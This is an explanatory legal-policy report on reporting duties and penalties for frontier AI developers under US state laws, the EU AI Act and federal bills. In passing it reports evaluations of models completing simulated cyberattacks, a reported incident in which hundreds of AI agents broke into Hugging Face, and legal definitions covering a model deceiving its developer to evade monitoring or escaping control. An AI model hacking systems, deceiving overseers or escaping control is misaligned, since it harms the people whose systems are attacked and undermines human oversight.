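# Criminal Liability for AI Developers Under Safety-Reporting Laws: Why Lawmakers Have Been Reluctant and What the Alternatives Are

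## Safety-reporting duties and the kinds of penalty behind them

Safety-reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell the public or a government body how they manage the gravest risks, what their safety tests found, and when something has gone badly wrong. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws since 2024. A company that breaks one mostly faces a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state without a criminal conviction. Whether some failures to report should instead be crimes depends on what the company failed to do and what a criminal penalty would add to a civil one.

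### Who has to report

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until it produces useful output. Lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic this takes as a rough measure of how capable, and so how dangerous, the model might be. Under California's law, a company is a frontier developer if its model takes more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train, counting later modifications (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer takes on heavier duties once its annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passes $500 million.

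Both thresholds are crude. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), business groups told California's legislature that small companies can also build risky models, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites estimates as of May 2026 that put only three models above the computing threshold. The true number is probably higher, since developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used.

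### What a safety test result looks like

Safety test results are what a developer or an outsider finds when testing a model for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. One such test is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to measure hacking ability. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. They let it process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), give it ten attempts, and count the steps it completes.

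AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole simulated attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. It drew no stronger conclusion because the simulation has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

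Readers need these details to interpret a report's results. AISI found that the model's performance kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the cap. A company that ran the same test with a fraction of the tokens could publish an accurate but lower score, and a reader who did not know the token limit would underestimate the model. Readers also need to know whether safeguards were on. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test again that summer, they switched off the American models' protective filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

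That second round, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also suggests that a test result reaching a regulator four months late would already have been out of date. The leading American models now averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

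Developers publish their own findings in model reports, also called system cards. Typically, the company names a capability, compares it with a threshold it set in advance, and states what it did in response. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, meaning that the model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its protections in response.

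Developers vary in how much they write beyond that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that system cards differ widely in depth, which can leave the false impression that some models are safer than others. Researchers have begun to propose standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three system cards from the spring of 2025 with a checklist for reporting such evaluations, to find where developers could make their results clearer. Until such a standard has legal force, a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a thin report counts as reporting at all.

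### The three duties

The duty to publish a safety plan applies earliest in a model's life. The plan (a "framework" or "protocol" in most statutes) sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when a test finds them, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found this duty in all of them. Lawmakers have mostly left the content to the company. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California's law prescribes no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A large developer must then comply with what it wrote. Because the company is in effect drafting part of the law that binds it, a cautious legal department has some reason to promise little.

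A duty to disclose test results usually applies when a developer releases a model. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and may redact trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Some results go to a government office in confidence instead. Under California's law, these include assessments of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The expert group that advised California's governor justified disclosure by pointing to the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more about their models than outsiders do, and without a duty to disclose, they choose what to reveal.

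Developers file incident reports to notify a government body, within a fixed time, that a defined dangerous event has happened. The listed events are few and severe. California's list, as AGORA reproduces it, covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model, when any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The last event on the list is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Only this last event can require a report before anyone has been hurt. Deadlines in the laws that CSIS compared range from 24 hours, when there is an imminent threat to life, to 15 days for less urgent cases.

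### Administrative, civil and criminal penalties

The table gives the usual position. Particular statutes depart from it.

| | Administrative penalty | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | A regulator, which imposes the penalty itself | A government lawyer, who sues in court | A public prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | Usually more likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
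| Who can face it | Company or individual | Company or individual | Company or individual |
| Prison | No | No | Yes, for individuals |
| Stigma | Slight | Moderate, with no criminal record | Conviction and criminal record |
| Can an insurer or employer pay? | Often the employer; insurance varies | Often the employer; insurance varies | Sometimes a fine; never a prison term |

A civil penalty is a punishment that the state seeks through civil procedure. The government sues and keeps the money, and victims of the conduct get none of it. In a speech on the website of the High Court of Australia (2006), that country's Chief Justice described civil process as typically a private matter, in which one party seeks damages from another for breach of contract or some other wrong.

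Borrowing civil procedure gives the government large advantages. According to Freiberg and O'Malley's *State Intervention and the Civil Offense*, these include an easier standard of proof, the power to hold more people responsible, and freedom from having to prove a guilty state of mind. Suppose a company's emails suggest that it probably knew of an incident three weeks before it told anyone, but could reasonably be read another way. A civil court could find against the company, but a criminal court should acquit because, as Mondaq's *Civil proceedings* explains, it can convict only if it has no reasonable doubt. Defendants in criminal trials therefore often offer no evidence and only attack the prosecution's.

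When New Zealand's Law Commission asked for public comment on civil penalties, the NZ Herald noted that they could reach $1 million for an individual and asked whether the state should be able to impose such a sum on the balance of probabilities. The usual answer is that the individual does not risk imprisonment, which a paper on the website of the Australian Academy of Law lists among the features that distinguish these proceedings from a prosecution. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 2015, when it held that a civil tax penalty was administrative and that the woman facing it could not claim the constitutional protections of a person charged with an offence.

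Criminal and civil penalties differ less for a company, since no court can imprison a corporation and a criminal fine costs the same as a civil penalty of equal size. A conviction mainly adds condemnation, along with side effects such as the possible loss of government contracts. On this basis, *Ensuring appropriate and effective regulation of corporations*, from the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), an official advisory body, proposed that corporate conduct should be a crime only when it deserves the community's denunciation and the stigma of a conviction is fitting. Under the wider scheme that JD Supra's *Rebalancing Criminal and Civil Regulation* summarises, minor breaches would draw a fixed administrative penalty with no court involved, and courts would impose civil penalties where a case called for judgement. The law would then no longer group filing a form late with concealing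 a disaster merely because both are failures to report.

The person liable for a penalty is not always the one who pays it. Large companies commonly agree to cover their executives' legal costs, and liability insurance for directors and officers pays for many civil claims. Policies often exclude fines, however, and many legal systems forbid insurance against deliberate wrongdoing. Depending on the contract and the jurisdiction, an executive who faces a personal civil penalty may therefore lose little of his own money. Much of the case for criminal liability rests on the fact that nobody else can serve his prison sentence. This argument applies only to individuals, since a company cannot be imprisoned.

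### Five ways to break a reporting law

"Failing to report" covers at least five different breaches:

- Not testing: the developer never ran the test, so it has no result to disclose.
- Not filing: the developer has a plan, a result or an incident that it must report, and sends nothing.
- Filing late: the report is complete and true but misses the deadline.
- Filing falsely: the report contains a statement that is untrue on a point that matters, or omits something important enough to mislead.
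- Disobeying an order: a government body or a judge has told the developer to suspend or restrict a model, and the developer carries on.

A failure to test is the breach that most easily escapes a reporting law. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from the company's own safety plan. It covers a skipped test only if the plan promised that test. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would close this gap by creating an outright duty to test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Incident-reporting rules have the same weakness when the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the event, because a developer that does not look for incidents will find few to report.

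Late filing can have an innocent cause. California's business lobby objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for a 60-day period to correct mistakes before any penalty applied. California's law lets a developer amend an incident report as it learns more. Judging whether a filing was false is also difficult because test results change. Within three weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of its evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. Such a revision does not make the original card false. To show that a filing was false when the company made it, an investigator needs to know what the company knew at the time. Some laws also excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

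Disobeying an order differs from the other breaches because the developer has received a specific instruction and can hardly claim to have been confused about what the law required. It is also possible only if someone has the power to give the order. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Congress had passed no federal AI law when that report appeared in October 2026.

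Most of the disagreement over criminal liability depends on which of these breaches carries the criminal penalty, and people on opposite sides are often discussing different ones. California's business groups were arguing about late and incomplete filing when they complained of a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error". Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence carries up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, but that sentence is for building what the law forbids, and a missed report would not trigger it. A legislator could consistently vote against prison for a late notice but for it when a company has hidden a deadly incident from the government.

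## What today's AI laws do when a developer does not report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report on safety, but none makes failing to report a crime. The laws differ in the size of the penalty and who decides it, and they do not cover some serious cases in which a developer stays silent.

The three American laws share most of their wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) with a final version much closer to California's SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. The EU's AI Act is far broader. The relevant part covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range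 of tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plan and audit from January 1, 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers (over 10^26 training operations); most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models; the main safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk" |
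| What the public gets | Safety plan; a report with each new model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training data |
| What the government gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use | As California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As New York, plus the redacted audit report | Serious-incident reports; documents on request |
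| Which body receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and, for incidents, also the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | As New York | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
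| Who enforces | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | The Commission, by its own decision |
| False statements | Separate ban, same maximum penalty | As California | As California | Fine for incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission |

### The three state laws

The state laws' reporting duties cover more developers than their penalties do. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to those above the revenue threshold. New York's clause has the same limit. So does the Illinois clause, at least in the version that the state Senate passed, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If a company with $200 million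 in revenue trained a model above the computing threshold, lost control of it, and hid a resulting death, it would break the reporting rule in all three states but owe nothing under any of the three penalty clauses. Other laws might still apply, since the acts leave existing duties and remedies in place.

The incident deadlines differ in both their length and when they start. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In New York the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. If a developer's engineers find logs on a Monday suggesting that a model escaped its controls and injured someone, and an internal inquiry confirms this three weeks later, the company could argue in California that it discovered the incident only when the inquiry ended.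 Its deadline would then fall about five weeks after the logs were found. In New York and Illinois the report would probably be due that first Thursday. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's law.

By default, large developers in all three states must submit summaries of risks from internal use every three months. A California developer can switch to another "reasonable" schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to the change.

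The three laws have almost identical rules on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own safety plan. The ban covers any statement, including a blog post or an interview. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. All three laws excuse reasonable statements made in good faith.

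A developer that lies therefore faces the same maximum penalty as one that files a form late. Courts must set the amount by the severity of the violation, so a judge can, and presumably would, impose a larger penalty for concealment than for an oversight, but only up to that maximum. The penalty clauses don't distinguish deliberate violations from careless ones, a distinction most criminal offences depend on.

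California and New York set the maximum penalty "per violation" and do not expressly raise it for longer delays, since neither states whether each day of delay is a new violation. New York does impose a daily penalty for violating a much less important requirement, the disclosure statement. A large developer must file a statement listing its business names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. If the developer has no statement on file or leaves false information in it uncorrected, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, without going to court. A company that went a year without filing would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. In principle, New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without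 a current statement. The Illinois bill had the same $1,000 daily penalty when it left the Senate.

Illinois's requirements take effect in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the safety plan and audit from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the yearly outside audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The act gives no separate start date for the report that accompanies each new model, so on its wording that requirement applies from 2027. A large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety plan, but Illinois does not require the plan until 2028. This mismatch may not matter much in practice, because the same companies already need a plan in California.

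### How the maximums came down

Both California and New York considered maximum penalties ten times as high as the ones they enacted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that New York's 2025 version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's signed act uses New York's lower figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

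The duties shrank too, which may matter more than the money. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, as described in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. The final law added the condition of death or injury. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help build a weapon, California would now have no right to an incident report until someone was harmed.

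The July draft would also have made developers publish the results of any risk assessment made under their safety plan, including those by outside contractors. If releasing a model posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it went ahead. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, and it does not require that explanation. It also moved the internal-use assessments from public disclosure to confidential filings.

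### The EU's fines and why they are administrative

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power to examine a model. The EU kept to this date but delayed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules will now apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

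Once a company's worldwide turnover passes €500 million, 3% of turnover exceeds the €15 million figure, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for every large developer. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. In California, the same company would risk $1 million per violation.

The EU AI Act places its heavier safety duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Most of the resulting paperwork stays with the provider until someone asks for it. Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation and information from the provider, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request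 or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Much of the European system therefore depends on the Commission asking good questions, unlike the state laws, which rely on developers to file without prompting.

These fines are administrative. The Commission sets the amount itself, and the company can then challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. Article 101 sets no separate penalty for executives.

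The EU could not have written a prison term directly into the AI Act, because the Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Article 83(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to set minimum definitions of crimes and punishments in areas where it has already harmonised the rules, but only through directives, which each member state must write into its own law. Common criminal rules must also be "essential" to making the policy work. Governments insisted on such limits because criminal law is closely tied to national sovereignty, and their courts, prosecutors and sentencing traditions differ widely.

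In 2014 the EU passed a regulation on insider dealing and market manipulation with administrative penalties, and a separate directive requiring member states to make serious, intentional cases criminal. Lawmakers who wanted a European crime of concealing AI test results could follow the same model, but they would need a new directive and probably some evidence that administrative fines had failed. As of October 2026, enforcement is only two months old, so there is little evidence on whether fines work.

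### A dangerous test result withheld for 60 days

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model, finds that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and tells no one outside the company for 60 days. All three state laws list such help first among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. If all the laws are fully in force, whether the company has broken any of them depends mainly on what it does with the model during those 60 days.

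If the model stays inside the company, the developer has probably broken none of the state laws. The test result is not a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer to escape monitoring, so the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines never start. The developer might mention the finding in its quarterly summary of internal-use risks, but day 60 can easily fall before the next summary is due. The company could also argue that it never has to report the result to the state, because a test of how a malicious customer might use the model does not assess internal use.

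If the developer's own safety plan promises to notify a government agency within 30 days of finding such a capability, however, missing that deadline violates the plan and carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Now suppose the company releases the model on day 20, with a system card that describes its biological testing but omits the alarming result. If the company ran the test under its safety plan, the law required it to summarise the result by the release date, so the card violates the law. The card is probably also a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which is a second violation. If the plan called for safeguards that the company never installed, that is a third. California's Attorney General could then seek up to $3 million. In New York or Illinois the maximum might reach $7 million ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other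 two), though a court might not treat violations in a single lawsuit as "subsequent" ones. The company would face the same maximums even if it disclosed the result on day 25.

If the model was already on sale when the company ran the test, the company could stay silent until its next release unless its plan obliged it to act. The state laws require a new report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but they contain no general duty to update an old report after a worrying discovery. The company could not keep assuring customers that the model is useless for making biological weapons, because it would now know that this is false. It is less clear whether leaving an old, once-accurate system card on its website counts as a misleading statement.

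In the EU, too, the finding is not a serious incident, because the term covers harm that has already occurred. For a systemic-risk model on the market, the developer must still document its evaluations and reduce the risks it finds. The Act does not require it to report each result unprompted, although companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have promised the AI Office a report on every such model by the time of release. If the Commission requests the biological test results on day 30 and the company leaves this one out, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The company could also be fined for selling the model without dealing with the danger, even if it had answered every question honestly.

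If California made its civil penalty criminal without changing developers' duties, a developer that hid a dangerous result about an unreleased model would usually still have committed no offence. Lawmakers would first have to require developers to hand over such results.

New York may not need a new statute to require developers to report dangerous test results within a few days. The RAISE Act lets its new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. Such a rule would arguably fit that power, though a developer might challenge it as going beyond what the legislature intended. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar authority. That office's main rulemaking power lets it accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own.

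### The enforcement record

New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because neither law takes effect until January 2027. California's record will be hard for outsiders to assess because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only a yearly summary, starting in January 2027, that combines the incidents and removes the names. The summary will give readers some idea of how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies reported late or how many incidents went unreported. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would be public, but it would show only the failures that the state had detected.

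In late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers, the Commission disclosed that it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act and notes that it followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

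The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Receiving a request is therefore not a sign of suspicion. The requests are a first step and do not establish a violation. But each recipient now faces specific questions from a regulator that can fine it for a misleading answer, which no American developer faces under the state laws.

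The US federal government relied on voluntary measures in 2026. An executive order in June covered the review of AI models, and the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord in September. Neither carries a penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

State law can give such promises some force indirectly. If a company falsely claims in public to be keeping a promise about catastrophic risk, the claim may be a materially false statement under SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. California can also designate federal guidance on incident reporting as a substitute for its own rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then does not follow the guidance violates California law, even if the federal government made the guidance optional. Both routes depend on state laws that some members of Congress have proposed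 to override.

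## Proposals to attach criminal penalties to AI safety duties

Politicians in the United States and Canada have proposed prison terms for AI developers several times since 2022, but rarely for failing to report. Most of the proposed sentences are for releasing a model that the government has banned, defying an order to shut one down, or letting an AI system cause harm. Under the same bills, a developer that failed to report a dangerous incident would usually face only a financial penalty, as it would under the state laws.

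### Withholding information

For about a year, withholding AI safety test results from the US government was probably a federal crime. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states later adopted, to describe their training plans to the federal government, explain how they protected their model weights, and hand over the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The order set no penalty of its own, but it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information about it. Section 705 of that Act punishes anyone who wilfully fails to supply required information with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

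The Department of Commerce began demanding the information in January 2024, and that September it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. There is no public record of a prosecution. A $10,000 fine would not deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so any deterrent came from the possible jail term. To jail someone, prosecutors would have had to prove that the person deliberately refused to report.

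Congress never debated whether hiding a test result should be a crime. The penalty came from the Defense Production Act, which was written for other purposes, and it stopped applying to these reports when the executive order was revoked. A future president could restore it by issuing a new order, without a vote in Congress, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. Critics of the order doubted that a law about defence production could justify requiring routine reports on AI safety. A defendant would surely have raised that objection, but it never came before a court.

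Canada's government came closer to creating a specific crime of failing to report. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill introduced in June 2022, covered "high-impact" AI systems of any size, not just frontier models. A company responsible for such a system would have to notify a minister as soon as feasible if using it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Failing to do so would be a regulatory offence, which Canadian prosecutors bring in the criminal courts without having to prove intent. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable care. If convicted, it would face a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Courts could also fine individuals but could not imprison them.

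In its AI bill, the Canadian government reserved prison for what it called true criminal offences. One was making an AI system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the system then caused such harm. The maximum sentence was five years less a day, just short of the point at which Canada's constitution guarantees a jury trial. A company could be fined up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued (its session ended early).

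In December 2024, five US senators led by Mitt Romney proposed requiring developers to submit test results, with only a civil penalty for violations. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, S. 5616), would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to design a standard test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Anyone who wanted to release a model above the 10^26 threshold would have had to run the test and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review, which it had to finish within 90 days, and banned the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. It could also have fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking any of these rules.

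Developers could face prison only after a ban, which had a strange result. The office could ban a model only after reviewing it, and a first review began only once the developer had given notice. A developer that skipped the test, told the government nothing and released its model therefore risked penalties of $1 million a day, while one that reported honest results and then released its model despite a ban risked ten years in prison.

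The gap would have mattered less for a public release, which is hard to miss. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release, and anyone who defied the court could have been jailed for contempt. A developer that left its worst result out of its submission would have been much harder to catch and might have passed its review. The existing federal law against lying to a government agency could have covered that omission, though S. 5616 did not mention that law. The testing duty did not apply to models that a developer kept for its own use.

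### Disobeying an order

The ten-year maximum in S. 5616 would have applied to anyone who had "knowingly deployed" a banned model. The clause mentioned only imprisonment, but courts could still have fined companies under general federal sentencing law, which allows fines for serious crimes of up to $500,000, or twice what the company gained or others lost. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

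In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a broader bill with the same maximum sentence, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its reporting duties are stricter than those in the state laws. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt. The penalties apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, so a company with $200 million in revenue, which would owe nothing under the state penalty clauses, would be liable.

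All the penalties for reporting failures are civil. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a developer had good reason to believe that its model had escaped its control but didn't report this until day 60, it would be 57 days late and could owe $57 million. California's maximum for the same delay might be $1 million. As under the state laws, lying in the public report on a new model would carry the same maximum as publishing it late.

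The bill would impose prison terms only for violating emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could use these orders to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who does so willfully, or who "willfully directs, induces, or procures" a violation, would face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both.

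For the company, the criminal fine is a much smaller threat than the civil penalty, because each day counts separately only for the civil penalty. A developer that ran a suspended model for ten days could owe $100 million in civil penalties, while a conviction might add $1 million, unless prosecutors used the general rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss. The criminal clause therefore mainly affects individuals. It covers people who direct a violation, so an executive could not avoid liability by having an engineer restart the model.

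The clause creates a risk for defendants that S. 5616 did not create in the same form. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before making a full finding. No court may review it until a final order replaces it, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed without being replaced, an executive could be prosecuted for defying an order that no judge had been allowed to examine. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, but the Secretary's own department runs it. During the Second World War, the Supreme Court accepted prosecutions for breaking price controls that defendants could not challenge at trial, but those defendants had been able to challenge the controls earlier in a special court.

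S. 5616 proposed ten years in prison for breaching a government decision about a particular model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced 19 months later, also has a criminal penalty for breaching such a decision, which some commentators wrongly called the first in a frontier-AI bill. The newer bill adds the power to stop a model that is already in use or has never left the company, and its criminal provision expressly covers the people who give the instructions.

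According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026. It had gone no further by early September. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, an unusually even split for a bill that would let the government switch off a product. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also bar states from setting their own frontier-AI reporting duties, a clause that targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state that wanted to make it a crime for AI developers to hide an incident would probably have to do so before Congress acted, and the federal law might then override it.

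### Causing harm

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want AI companies prosecuted for hacking by their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The immediate cause was a July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act.

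The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk, a company or person who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage or loss. An agent's developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack.

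"Reason to know" is a low standard for a crime, because it covers a company that should have discovered the danger but did not. Hawley's preview of the bill had sounded narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime and still lacked reasonable safeguards. If the law required actual knowledge, a developer would create evidence against itself each time it tested a model for hacking ability, so it might choose not to test. The "reason to know" standard removes much of the advantage of not testing, since a company that trains a powerful agent and declines to test it could still have had reason to know of the danger.

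Published test results would still help prosecutors. OpenAI, having rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, could hardly deny knowing that the model can hack. The main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the answer may not be obvious. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, said that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A jury might decide that a company is reckless to run agents it cannot supervise, or it might equally decide that automated monitoring is reasonable because nothing better exists.

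Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The hacking law it extends generally allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of deliberately breaking in and recklessly causing damage, and up to ten for causing damage on purpose. Hawley has said his legislation would increase criminal penalties. It could not apply to the July attack, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after the act.

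Under the criminal part of the bill, prosecutors would have to show that the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and at least should have known what its agent could do. This is not strict liability in the sense used here, although Hawley also compares AI agents to faulty products and press accounts have described his position as strict liability.

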